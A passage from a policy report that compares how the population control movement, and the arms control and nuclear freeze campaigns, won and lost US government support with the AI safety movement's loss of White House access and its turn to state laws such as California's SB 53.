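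Without these figures, it is hard to rule out that advocates lost some of their access because they had less money to spend on it. But a lack of money is unlikely to explain why they lost access to the White House. That access ended within days of Trump's inauguration, much too suddenly for a gradual decline in grants to have caused it, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) was still funding many advocates in 2026.

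## How did the population control movement win and lose the support of governments?

AI safety advocates lost their access to the White House less than two years ago, which is too recent to show what will last. The population control movement has a much longer history. It was a twentieth-century network of foundations, experts and officials that sought to slow population growth, above all in poor countries. In 1959 President Eisenhower refused to have anything to do with its programme. Ten years later President Nixon told his officials to give it high priority, and in 1984 President Reagan's White House rejected much of the reasoning behind the programme.

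### A network with few members

In 1952 John D. Rockefeller 3rd, an heir to the Standard Oil fortune, held an invitation-only conference in Williamsburg, Virginia, for leading demographers and Rockefeller Foundation officials. The conference led to the Population Council, which paid to train demographers around the world. The International Planned Parenthood Federation (IPPF), which links national family planning associations, started in London the same year. The historian Matthew Connelly tells their story in *Fatal Misconception* (2008), a highly critical history of the movement. Manela (2009) finds Connelly's account of this "population establishment" particularly compelling in a review of the book, *Reconceiving International History*.

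The network developed outside government because governments wouldn't take up the subject. Some UN officials wanted a world population policy, but Catholic, communist and Arab countries opposed them, as did the United States, which feared criticism at home and abroad. Private American donors paid for much of the early work, and the experts they supported went directly to foreign leaders. Frank Notestein, a Princeton demographer, showed intrauterine devices (IUDs) to Pakistan's military ruler, Ayub Khan, who was enthusiastic about them.

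Some of the donors were eccentric. Hugh Moore, who made his fortune from Dixie Cups, thought fewer poor people would mean fewer communists. Clarence Gamble, a household-products heir, set up his own fund when the main organisations refused to give him control.

The movement had very few ordinary members. Zero Population Growth, the closest it came to a mass-membership group, began only in 1968, after federal funding had started. The people whose fertility the movement wanted to reduce had almost no part in running it.

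### Washington opens

In 1959 a presidential committee on military aid recommended that the United States help countries, on request, to plan for rapid population growth, a subject well outside its chairman's brief. The chairman was William Draper, an investment banker and retired general. President Eisenhower shared Draper's worry but rejected the advice. He didn't want a fight over birth control just before an election in which the Democrats might nominate a Catholic, according to *Once Upon a Time*, a history by PAI, an advocacy group that Draper later helped to found. Eisenhower changed his mind after leaving office, and by 1964 he and Harry Truman were honorary co-chairmen of a Planned Parenthood council.

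John F. Kennedy, a Catholic, authorised American support for a UN resolution on birth control assistance in 1962. Lyndon Johnson's administration began paying for family planning projects overseas in 1965. Johnson said that five dollars spent on population control was worth a hundred spent on development. He also used food aid to press India to meet its family planning targets when the country was threatened with famine, as Helen Epstein recounts in The New York Review of Books.

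Congress soon went further than the White House. In 1967 it wrote population programmes into the main foreign aid law and reserved $35 million for them the following year. Twelve Democrats and six Republicans sponsored the Senate bill. Most of the money went through the US Agency for International Development (USAID), where Reimert Ravenholt was population chief. Also in 1967, the UN set up a trust fund that became the UN Fund for Population Activities (UNFPA), with the United States as its largest contributor.

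Nixon sent Congress the first presidential message on population in 1969, and Rockefeller later chaired a national commission on the subject. In December 1970, before the commission had reported its findings, the House passed the Family Planning Services and Population Research Act by 298 votes to 32. The act authorised $382 million over three years for domestic services and research.

George H. W. Bush, then a young Republican congressman from Texas, was one of the act's main sponsors. Twenty years earlier his father, Prescott, had narrowly lost a Senate race in Connecticut after a newspaper columnist reported his links to Planned Parenthood. By 1970 the son could champion the same cause, and his colleagues only teased him with the nickname "Rubbers".

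### Poor countries push back

The movement's leaders hoped that the 1974 World Population Conference in Bucharest would produce a global plan. At the conference, many poor countries argued that population problems were symptoms of an unfair world economy, and called for a new economic order. According to the encyclopedia entry *Conferences, International Population*, they also thought a single global policy would undermine their sovereignty.

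Connelly calls Bucharest the movement's "Waterloo", but PAI describes the plan that 135 countries adopted there as solidly supportive of family planning. Both can be right, because governments accepted family planning services but rejected the idea that outsiders should set targets for them.

The Bucharest conference did little immediate damage to support for population control in Washington. Charles Robinson, who chaired a committee of senior officials, later recommended a bigger USAID population programme, generally in line with a secret 1974 national security study. Gerald Ford vetoed health bills that included money for domestic family planning in 1974 and 1975, but Congress overrode him in 1975.

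India's programme did more harm to the movement's reputation. The country had put family planning in its first five-year plan in 1952, before most foreign donors were interested, and it relied heavily on sterilisation. In 1971 an official in Gujarat boasted of a world record after doctors there sterilised 223,060 people in sixty days. The IPPF reported that India was "going wild" with its sterilisation camps and advised donors to halt their support.

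Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in 1975, and her son Sanjay led a campaign that combined forced sterilisation with slum clearance. Officials demanded proof of sterilisation before granting land, irrigation water, electricity, rickshaw licences or medical care. The government reported that doctors carried out more than eight million sterilisations in 1976–77. A Swedish diplomat who toured a project funded by his government and the World Bank admitted that stories of young men being dragged to the clinics were true "in far too many cases". Voters removed Gandhi's party from office in 1977.

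China began its one-child policy at the end of the 1970s. From 1983 it required an IUD for women with one child, sterilisation for parents of two or more, and abortion for unauthorised pregnancies. Manela points out that Chinese leaders conceived the policy with few international connections, so it should not be treated as the Western network's creation. He thinks Connelly gives too little attention to the Asian officials who wanted and controlled these programmes.

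But the IPPF and UNFPA went on supporting China's family planning association, some of whose leaders also worked for the government. In 1983 the UN gave its first Population Award to Indira Gandhi and to Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's programme. American opponents of family planning could now accuse UNFPA, which Congress funded, of helping to run a coercive programme.

### Critics at home

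Feminists objected that the men who ran the programmes treated women as targets. Clinics and funders measured success by the number of users or sterilisations, which gave them little reason to care what happened to patients afterwards. In the 1960s the Population Council sent India large shipments of unsterile IUDs with too few inserters. In the 1970s USAID bought thousands of Dalkon Shields, a defective IUD, at a discount while American patients were suing the manufacturer. Doctors had fitted the device in nearly half a million women in 42 developing countries by the 1975 recall.

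Some of the criticism came from within the movement. Donald Critchlow's *Birth Control, Population Control, and Family Planning* (1995) cites letters that Joan Dunlop, an adviser to Rockefeller, sent Rockefeller in the spring of 1974, in which she argued that contraceptives alone would not solve the problem. Rockefeller told the Bucharest conference that the field needed rethinking. The following year a foundation official wrote that population work had to go "beyond lip service" in taking account of social conditions. These critics wanted different programmes, but most still wanted governments to pay for birth control.

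Economists disputed the claim that population growth held back economic growth. According to Epstein, studies in the 1950s had found a modest link between lower fertility and economic growth, but later work largely refuted them. Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that more people would mean more ideas and greater wealth in the long run. Many other economists were less optimistic. A US National Research Council panel concluded in 1986 that slower population growth would probably help most poor countries, though it found much weaker effects than the alarmists of the 1960s had claimed.

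The anti-abortion movement could offer a Republican president a large bloc of voters, which neither the feminists nor the economists could. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion in 1973, Senator Jesse Helms persuaded Congress to ban the use of foreign aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. The Republican platform of 1980 opposed abortion, and Reagan won that year with the support of religious conservatives. *Intended Consequences* (Critchlow, 1999) describes how the argument moved from a philanthropic elite to grass-roots groups polarised over abortion.

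Some politicians opposed abortion but supported contraception. Mark Hatfield, a Republican who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, consistently voted against abortion but fought for family planning money because he thought family planning prevented abortions. He was increasingly unusual in his party, though. George H. W. Bush dropped his earlier views when he became Reagan's running mate.

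In December 1981 Reagan's budget office proposed ending all American funding for family planning overseas. Career officials at the State Department and USAID defeated the proposal before it reached Congress. They couldn't do the same three years later, because by then the White House was writing the policy itself.

### Mexico City, 1984

The White House memo *International Conference on Population* (1984) shows that the president's policy office wrote the first draft of the American position for that summer's UN conference in Mexico City. The office sent the draft to the State Department for comment on 30 May. Two weeks later, USAID's administrator, Peter McPherson, replied with a complete rewrite, now in the Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (5)*.

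McPherson wanted the paper to describe what the programmes had achieved and to set a goal of giving 80% of people access to contraception. He also objected to a plan to cut off any organisation that advocated abortion. He argued that judging groups by what they advocated rather than what they did would be needlessly controversial. White House staff changed the wording to "perform or promote", partly to reduce the risk of a free-speech challenge, and later to "perform or actively promote".

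The statement of 13 July, in the Reagan Library's *United Nations Population, Aid, Abortion (1)*, became famous for saying that population growth is "of itself, a neutral phenomenon". It blamed excessive government control of poor countries' economies, and pessimism in rich ones, for turning a manageable boom into a crisis. But a few pages later it said that rapid population growth diverts resources from investment and makes development harder.

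The contradiction probably comes from how the White House assembled the text. Much of the second half repeats, almost word for word, an earlier draft with notes from the State Department and other agencies. The White House removed the principle that spending should keep pace with the problem and called population aid "a part" of development assistance instead of "an integral part", but it still promised to continue that aid.

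The day before the statement, the head of the delegation, the conservative former senator James Buckley, asked for a ban on family planning money for any country that used coercion to meet population targets. He got the ban, but the final version used the narrower term "forcible coercion".

Many observers thought Reagan was trying to please the Republican right during his re-election campaign. Ten years later, the political scientist Jason Finkle told the Los Angeles Times that both Reagan and Clinton had been loyal to their supporters on abortion and had probably believed in what they were doing (*U.S. Population Team Has Changed Jerseys in Last Decade*, 1994). As the White House abandoned the old American view of population growth, many more poor countries were coming round to it. They had become worried about their own population growth and had taken action, according to EBSCO's *United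 Nations Holds a Population Conference*.

The new rules on abortion, known as the Mexico City policy or, to critics, the global gag rule, applied from January 1985. A foreign organisation that wanted USAID's family planning money had to certify that it would not perform or actively promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with money from other sources. Foreign governments and American charities did not have to make this promise.

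The IPPF refused to sign and lost a grant of $11.5 million, about a sixth of its budget. It had been spending about $400,000 a year on work related to abortion, less than 1% of its budget, but its constitution didn't allow it to dictate policy to its member associations. About 400 foreign organisations did sign, including 44 of the IPPF's affiliates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Family Planning*. A study that USAID commissioned in 1990 found that some groups went further than the rules required because they feared losing their funding.

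Planned Parenthood's American federation sued, and an appeals court ordered USAID to negotiate a grant without the new conditions while the case continued. The federation's international arm therefore received between $4.7 million and $9.4 million a year until the federation lost the case in 1990.

The United States cut off UNFPA's funding in stages. At the Mexico City conference, Buckley and McPherson released $19 million that the agency had been seeking for two months, The Christian Science Monitor reported. In 1985 Congress passed the Kemp-Kasten amendment, which bars American money for any organisation that supports or helps manage a programme of coercive abortion or involuntary sterilisation. The administration decided that this applied to UNFPA's work in China, and withheld $10 million of a $46 million contribution in 1985 and all funding from 1986 onwards.

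The case against UNFPA was weaker than the case against China. In 2002 a team sent to China by George W. Bush's State Department found no evidence that the agency had knowingly supported coercion. The team recommended releasing UNFPA's US funding, but the administration withheld it.

Abortion politics was probably the main reason the movement lost support in Washington. American spending kept rising after Bucharest and the Emergency, and most feminist critics didn't want it to stop. Reagan's officials used the economists' doubts to justify a change that his supporters wanted for other reasons, and China's abuses gave them a legal argument against UNFPA. Congress still voted $290 million for population assistance in 1985, $40 million more than USAID had requested.

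### Cairo and a new purpose

Bill Clinton cancelled the Mexico City policy within days of taking office in January 1993 and restored funding for UNFPA. The following year, more than 180 countries sent representatives to the International Conference on Population and Development in Cairo. There, women's health activists, family planning organisations and public health experts persuaded governments to stop setting numerical targets for contraception or births and instead support each woman's own decisions, health, education and income. It was the first UN population conference to endorse "reproductive rights", according to the Center for Reproductive Law & Policy's *The Cairo Conference*.

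Connelly calls the Cairo programme the movement's "instrument of surrender", but many of the movement's people and organisations kept working under the new programme. Dunlop had become head of the International Women's Health Coalition, which helped to shape the programme. Steven Sinding, who had run USAID's population office under Reagan, later became the IPPF's director-general. In *The great population debates*, Sinding (2000) separates the argument over whether population growth is a problem from the argument over what to do about it, and thinks Cairo largely settled the second. That allowed people who disagreed about the danger of population growth to support the same clinics.

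Governments could now defend family planning without predicting famine. But those who still thought rapid population growth was dangerous had to accept a programme whose main aim was no longer to slow it.

### Did the programmes lower fertility?

Birth rates fell across most of the developing world between the 1960s and the 1990s, and the movement's defenders claimed some of the credit. Critchlow gives the movement considerable credit. Epstein replies that in the two decades before Cairo, births fell about as fast in places with limited programmes as in those with aggressive ones. Connelly attributes most of the change to the emancipation of women, citing research in which women's education is the strongest correlate of lower fertility.

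In a review of Connelly's *Fatal Misconception*, the demographer McQuillan (2010) objects that Connelly used little demographic evidence. Historical research suggests that some couples in nineteenth-century Europe would have limited their families if they had known how. If the same was true in poor countries, supplying contraceptives could have lowered births without changing how many children people wanted. McQuillan also thinks that alarm about population growth may have helped bring birth rates down, and that officials in the 1960s had good reason to worry because growth kept exceeding projections.

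In 1994 the economist Lant Pritchett compared countries and found that differences in how many children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in how many they had. This suggests that the supply of contraceptives matters fairly little. The best test of a single programme suggests that it matters more. From 1977, health workers in the Matlab district of Bangladesh took contraceptives door to door in about half the villages. By 1996 fertility was roughly 15% lower in those villages than in the others.

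These results are compatible because a well-run service can speed up the decline, even though most of it comes from people wanting smaller families. In the Haitian slum of Cité Soleil, where women depended on men who expected children, only about 10% of women were using contraception regularly several years after a USAID-supported clinic opened. An earlier Haitian project that combined family planning with pig farming and small loans had reached 40% of couples.

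Coercion is even harder to defend on these grounds. China's fertility rate fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979, before the one-child policy, though officials also used heavy pressure in their birth control campaign of the 1970s.

The movement's access to government does not seem to have depended on any of this evidence. Johnson and Congress backed the programmes before anyone could know whether they worked, and Reagan's White House said in 1984 that the approach "has not worked" while birth rates were falling in much of the world.

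### The money that survived

Since 1984 every change of party in the White House has reversed the Mexico City policy. Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Joe Biden cancelled it, and George W. Bush and Donald Trump restored it. In his first term Trump also extended it from family planning to all global health aid. Biden cancelled it in 2021, and Trump restored it in January 2025. American funding for UNFPA has mostly followed the same pattern. George H. W. Bush, who kept the policy, vetoed a $14 billion foreign aid bill in 1989 because it included $15 million for UNFPA.

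The total budget changed less predictably, because Congress decided it.

| Budget year | US money for family planning overseas | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $35 million | Congress's first reserved sum |
| 1985 | $290 million | First year of the Mexico City policy |
| 1994 | About $585 million | Clinton, with a Democratic Congress |
| 1996 | $356 million | Clinton, with a new Republican Congress |
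| 1997–2000 | $385 million a year | The same divided government |
| 2001 | Up to $425 million | A deal before George W. Bush took office |
| 2009 | $545 million | Obama's first year, with a Democratic Congress |

The figures come from PAI, the Congressional Research Service and the Los Angeles Times, which may count slightly different programmes. American prices roughly doubled between 1985 and 2009, so the 2009 budget could buy about as much as the 1985 one, but for many more women.

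The largest cut in the table came under Clinton, who was sympathetic to the movement. After Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994, they cut the budget by 35% and released it in small monthly instalments. Hatfield, a Republican who fought the change, calculated that the delays and conditions made it equivalent to an 85% cut. In 1999 the Republicans also forced Clinton to accept a limited version of the Mexico City policy for a year in exchange for approving payment of almost $1 billion that the United States owed the UN.

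Trump's first full budget proposed no funding for family planning overseas, but Congress kept the funding roughly level. No president had proposed eliminating it since the programme began.

But the programme had by then lost nearly all its Republican allies. In 1999, 79 House Republicans voted against ending the funding. In 2019, all 186 who were present voted to remove its guaranteed minimum, though that amendment wouldn't itself have cut the budget. In 2022, PAI counted two Republican supporters in the Senate and none in the House.

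The organisations also outlasted the idea of population control. The Population Council, the IPPF and UNFPA still exist, and Zero Population Growth became Population Connection in 2002. In the United States, the 1970 act still funds contraception and other reproductive health care for people on low incomes, and has served tens of millions of them. But in July 2025 Trump's administration closed USAID, which had run the overseas programme since the 1960s, and moved its remaining work to the State Department. Congress had not voted to abolish the agency.

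## How far does the population control precedent apply to AI safety?

Critics have compared the two movements since at least 2023, mostly as an insult. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), with Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer to predict that advanced AI will kill everyone. When Ehrlich died in March 2026, Faster, Please!'s *America's worst public intellectual, RIP* also compared the two men. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) includes overpopulation and AI in a series of predicted disasters, along with nuclear war, pollution and global warming.

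These writers mainly compare forecasts and public fears. The comparison below instead covers how the two movements won and lost the support of governments. It is original to this report, and historians of population policy might well dispute parts of it.

### Where the movements are alike

Population control most resembles AI safety in how donors funded expert advice to governments. *How Foundations Got the U.S. Government Invested in International Population Control* (Merchant, 2016) reports that Americans who worried about population growth after 1945 feared it would make poor countries more powerful or more open to communism. Those countries had no reason to share that worry, so the foundations needed an argument that appealed to them. The Population Council, which let the Rockefeller and Ford foundations keep some distance from birth control, sponsored a study by Ansley Coale and Edgar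 Hoover. The study, published in 1958, found that lower fertility could speed up economic growth, and the Council sent it to heads of state in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

William Draper's committee cited the study in 1959, but Catholic bishops objected to its advice. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, was frustrated that religion and politics had blocked a scientific recommendation. After leaving the White House, he set up a committee at the National Academy of Sciences and asked philanthropists to pay for a report. The report, published in 1963, largely repeated the 1958 findings and recommended that the government support programmes that the Population Council and the IPPF had already started.

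Merchant calls Kennedy's offer of family planning help that year a direct response to the report. This may overstate the report's influence, because Kennedy had already backed a UN resolution on the subject in 1962. Even so, philanthropists had paid for the programmes, the research that justified them and the report that recommended them to the government.

Open Philanthropy's money followed a similar route, through CSET, RAND and Horizon. By 2022 it had given $260 million to work on the risks of advanced AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, estimates that a small circle of donors has given more than $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported her estimate after David Sacks cited her research. Her total includes money for studying the risks, so it overstates what donors spent on influencing governments.

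AI safety advocates have never had an endorsement as useful as the academy's report. Merchant argues that the report turned a political question into a scientific one, which gave Kennedy some protection from religious critics. The nearest equivalent, the international report led by Yoshua Bengio, makes no policy recommendations. Leading researchers also still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Advocates of population control and AI safety both predicted catastrophe, but the prediction mattered more to AI safety advocates' access. By the time Ehrlich's book appeared, Congress had already reserved money for population programmes, and officials had heard the less alarming argument that smaller families would help poor countries develop. In 2023, by contrast, AI executives met Rishi Sunak and discussed "existential threats" with him. If officials stop believing the prediction, AI safety advocates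 may have fewer other arguments to rely on.

Ehrlich's predictions failed badly. He expected famines to kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s. Fertility is now below replacement level in over half of all countries, and the UN expects world population to peak at just over 10 billion around 2080, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

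The economic argument for population control weakened too. In *Swimming?*, a set of conference slides about Connelly's history, Pritchett (2008) points out that economic growth slowed sharply in the 1980s, after population growth had already begun to slow. Economic growth also rose and fell too abruptly for demography, which changes slowly, to explain.

Ehrlich's failed forecast about food is very weak evidence about AI, though Pessimists Archive treats it as a reason to think Yudkowsky is wrong. Palladium is more careful and accepts that each prediction has to be judged on its own reasoning.

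Both movements also relied on officials more than on members. For a decade, AI safety donors paid for groups that urged elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and advocates have only recently turned to social media videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals.

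The population movement's history suggests that publicity alone won't provide that base. Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* about 20 times between 1968 and 1981 and reached millions of viewers. The White House still turned against the movement in 1984, when the movement's opponents had organised voters and the movement had very few.

The last similarity is that both movements lost White House support when a new coalition won the presidency, but Reagan's reversal was much slower than Trump's. *Charging Complicity in Abuses, Ignoring Beneficial Engagement* (2023), a history of the UNFPA dispute, describes how opponents of abortion unsuccessfully attacked family planning aid in 1980 and 1981. It credits Vice-President Bush and Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's ambassador to the UN, with helping to preserve UNFPA's funding during Reagan's first term. Biden's AI order had no comparable defenders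 in Trump's government, and it lasted less than a day after he took office.

### Where they differ

Population programmes acted on people's bodies. According to Vox's *A foundation-funded atrocity*, Western foundations were promoting sterilisation in India in the 1950s and 1960s, before the government's campaign of the 1970s. Some of the movement's leading figures openly defended force. Astral Codex Ten's *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* quotes Ehrlich's view that America should have helped India sterilise every man with three or more children: "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause."

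AI safety advocates have mostly asked governments to make companies test their models, report on them or get a licence. These measures can be costly and mistaken, and Pessimists Archive argues that delaying AI would kill people whom new drugs could have saved. But requiring a company to file a quarterly report is far less coercive than refusing to renew a man's rickshaw licence until he has been sterilised.

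Some danger of coercion remains. Yudkowsky has called for governments to track all sales of the chips used for AI and to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. In a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog by a writer close to effective altruism, one character argues that Ehrlich did nothing wrong given what he believed, because he took his case to governments and they agreed. The author rejects this argument but admits that he finds it hard to say where such reasoning should stop, a difficulty that faces anyone who believes human survival is at stake.

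A more ordinary risk is that advocates answer to nobody outside their own circle. The Wilson Quarterly's *Controlling Passions* describes population controllers so sure of their mission that they shielded much of their work from oversight, even by the people they were supposed to serve. Critics of effective altruism make a milder version of this complaint. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, told MIT Technology Review that a few funders with a particular ideology select, consciously or not, for ideas they like.

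The AI safety movement also has more to gain from what it fears than the population movement did. Rockefeller had nothing to gain from faster population growth, whereas some AI safety donors have invested in AI companies, and many advocates want advanced AI to exist eventually, provided it is safe. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, goes further, arguing that talk of catastrophe serves a campaign to get these technologies built. This argument is hard to reconcile with the licensing plans and the demands for a pause, but it does identify a conflict of interest that the population movement didn't have.

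Population policy was also much better established when it lost the president's support than AI safety policy was. Congress had been funding it for seventeen years, and the 1970 act covered the domestic services. The United States had provided 80% of UNFPA's money in 1968 and 1969, but during the 1970s it insisted that other countries together match its contributions, so the agency had other donors when Reagan cut it off. Biden's AI order was less than fifteen months old when Trump revoked it, and few people outside the government depended on anything it had created.

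Churches and anti-abortion groups fought population programmes on moral grounds, while much of the opposition to AI safety laws comes from companies and investors with a great deal of money at stake. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that campaigners against earlier technologies never faced corporations that might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. That figure is a guess and seems very high. However, companies are much easier to negotiate with than people who think a programme kills children, because companies will sometimes drop their opposition in return for a weaker rule or a longer deadline, and some of them want regulation.

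AI companies also have fewer voters behind them than the anti-abortion movement had. Voters in both parties already preferred caution in 2024, and public concern seems to have grown since. But support for caution may be shallow. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns.

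### What would have to happen in AI policy

Three things happened to population policy after 1984 that could also happen to AI safety.

| What happened to population policy | What would support the parallel | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Each change of party reversed the policy | The next Democratic president restores the reporting duty, and the next Republican cancels it | A Republican imposes a similar duty, or a Democrat doesn't restore it |
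| Supporters found a new justification | Officials who think catastrophe unlikely still defend the budget for testing | Testing loses its money when fear of catastrophe fades |
| Services continued under other names | The same tests continue, and officials act on the results | The office survives, but its tests stop or nobody uses them |

Population policy alternated partly because presidents had an easy legal way to change it. The president alone decides which organisations fall under the Kemp-Kasten amendment, and Congress has renewed the amendment almost unchanged every year since 1985. UNFPA is the only organisation that has ever lost funding under it.

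Evidence about UNFPA's work in China had surprisingly little effect on its US funding. *Charging Complicity in Abuses, Ignoring Beneficial Engagement* describes how UNFPA began a project there in 1998 to show that family planning could work without coercion. Congress then voted overwhelmingly to fund the agency, but George W. Bush withheld the money after an anti-abortion group accused it of complicity in abuses. Five on-site investigations contradicted the group's evidence. The article clearly takes UNFPA's side, but the State Department conducted one of those investigations itself.

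Presidents can reverse AI policy by executive order about as easily as they can reverse the Mexico City policy. But Republican presidents also had millions of anti-abortion voters who expected them to restore the Mexico City policy, and no comparable group demands an end to AI testing. In 2026, Trump himself gave the NSA power over standards for the most capable models, which doesn't look like the start of a policy that flips every time the presidency changes party. A Democratic president couldn't restore the reporting duty before January 2029, and completing the pattern would take another change of party after that.

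The second parallel has more evidence behind it. Pritchett divides the population movement into four factions: eugenicists, people afraid of a population bomb, advocates of women's rights, and believers in sexual freedom. By the 1990s the first two had lost respectability and the other two had gained it. In his account, the newly respectable factions dropped the others at the Cairo conference. They had once defended contraception because it met population targets and was also good for women. Now they could defend it just because it was good for women, and they would have supported it even if it had no effect on population. His slides aren't enough to prove such a tidy history, but they suggest a good question for AI policy, which is whether a testing programme would keep its supporters if they stopped believing in catastrophe.

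The precedent already applies to some extent, since Trump's officials kept the American AI centre for its work on national security. But the groups that won at the Cairo population conference had worked alongside the population movement for years. Their closest equivalents in AI, the researchers who worry about discrimination and other present harms, lost ground when the British AI institute turned to security. National security officials gained the most from that change, and they have less reason to tell the public what they find.

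A program that survives under another name may also be worth less in AI safety than it was in family planning. A clinic helps its patients even if no one in Washington still worries about population growth, but a model test protects people only if someone acts on the result by fixing the model, delaying its release or warning those at risk.

### What one case can show

Population control makes a convenient precedent because it won and then lost government support, so its likeness to AI safety partly results from how the case was chosen. In *New Report on Early Field Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) asked a different question, how young fields grow, and his cases included bioethics, the conservative legal movement and animal advocacy. Someone who chose a precedent from that list might be more hopeful about AI safety, or at least worried about different things.

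Congress increased population funding after Reagan turned against the population control movement, so a movement's programmes don't always end when it loses the White House. But one case isn't enough to establish how often programmes survive, or which of this movement's many features made the difference.

Arms control is a useful check on the population control precedent. From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons, and in 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Reagan took office in 1981 opposed to SALT II, the latest arms treaty with Moscow. He appointed several people who had campaigned against the treaty, and supporters of arms control lost much of their access.

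In 1987 Ronald Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. The US administration hadn't changed, but Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow and wanted an agreement. His advisers included scientists who had spent years talking to Americans about arms control. George H. W. Bush, another Republican, signed a further treaty in 1991. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency closed in 1999 under Bill Clinton, a Democrat who supported arms control, and its work moved to the State Department.

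The two movements therefore had different results after losing elite access. In arms control, Reagan had a foreign government to bargain with, and its American opponents couldn't hold him to his original position. The equivalent for AI might be an agreement with China that a Republican president wanted for his own reasons. Two cases are too few to show which outcome is more common, especially when both depend so heavily on Reagan.

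## Where did advocates turn when the White House closed to them?

In *How to Save the World*, Meyer argues that American campaigns against nuclear weapons tended to grow when experts took their arguments from government to the public. A few committed people protest all the time, and most of the country ignores them. Experts argue among themselves while they are fairly confident that officials will hear them. When they lose that confidence, those on the losing side look for outside support, which Meyer thinks suggests "less faith in democracy than desperation".

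The idea comes from Meyer's earlier research. In *Protest Cycles and Political Process*, Meyer (1993) examines the four occasions since 1945 when opposition to nuclear weapons spread well beyond the usual activists. In *Peace Protest and Policy*, Meyer (1993) points out that American nuclear policy was fairly stable over four decades while protest against it rose and fell enormously. The weapons' existence therefore can't explain the timing of the protests, so Meyer looks to changes in politics and policy around the activists.

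If his argument applies to AI safety, public campaigning should have grown after January 2025, led by people who had relied on meetings with officials.

### The nuclear freeze

Supporters of arms control lost much of their access to government when Reagan was elected. In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project had helped found, said his administration had created the conditions for a "popular revolt". It cited the administration's "bizarre rhetoric" about nuclear war, its orders for new weapons and its choice of arms control officials.

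The advocates' demand came from Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had already proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It was simple enough for anyone to understand and short enough to fit on a placard or a ballot paper.

The campaign for a nuclear freeze spread quickly. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze in March 1982, and nearly a million people marched in New York that June. Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reports that 30% of American voters had a freeze measure on their ballot that autumn. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico says that about 18 million people voted on these measures and 60% were in favour.

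Most of the marchers had no connection to arms control experts. *The Freeze Debate Heats Up*, an article from the time, describes church groups of every faith taking up the cause. Meyer observes that such groups use the methods they already know, so clergy preached about the bomb and teachers designed courses on it.

In the spring of 1982 the White House set up an interdepartmental group to counter the freeze campaign's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. A year later Reagan announced his plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which offered frightened voters an alternative to the freeze. Politicians who liked the freeze's popularity also diluted the proposal. Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) recounts that the House passed a freeze resolution in 1983 but the Republican Senate blocked it. In 1984 Reagan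 won 49 states against a Democrat who supported the freeze.

The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) dates the movement's decline from the New York march itself. Tarrow's account of protest cycles would attribute much of that decline to exhaustion. Meyer thinks people also stop marching when officials seem able to manage the problem. Reagan resumed arms talks and began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, and each concession made the next march seem less necessary.

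It is harder to say whether the marchers caused those concessions. Waging Nonviolence and Meyer both think they helped push Reagan towards negotiation. Meyer admits that officials rarely credit protesters, so the case rests on inference, and that Gorbachev's arrival in 1985 would have changed American policy to some extent anyway. Cortright (2025) argues in *Protest and Policy in the Iraq, Nuclear Freeze and Vietnam Peace Movements* that protest and work inside institutions can strengthen each other. He ran SANE, one of the main anti-nuclear groups, during the freeze campaign, so he knows it well but is hardly neutral. The campaign merged with SANE in 1987, and the combined group, now called Peace Action, claims over 100,000 members.

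The local votes had a serious weakness because state and local officials have no control over nuclear weapons. New Jersey's referendum, for example, passed in every county but was not binding.

### The states

States have power over AI companies, and several leading AI companies are based in California. Federalism therefore gave AI safety advocates, unlike the freeze campaigners, a second set of governments that could pass binding rules. Temperance campaigners used the states in the same way in the nineteenth century.

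The first big attempt, California's SB 1047, failed when Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Developers would have had to write safety plans, pay for annual outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be just as dangerous.

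He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report the following year put much of its emphasis on transparency. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, wrote a narrower bill along those lines. Newsom signed it, as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It puts its main duties on developers that pass the same computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

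- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it;
- tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with that much revenue.

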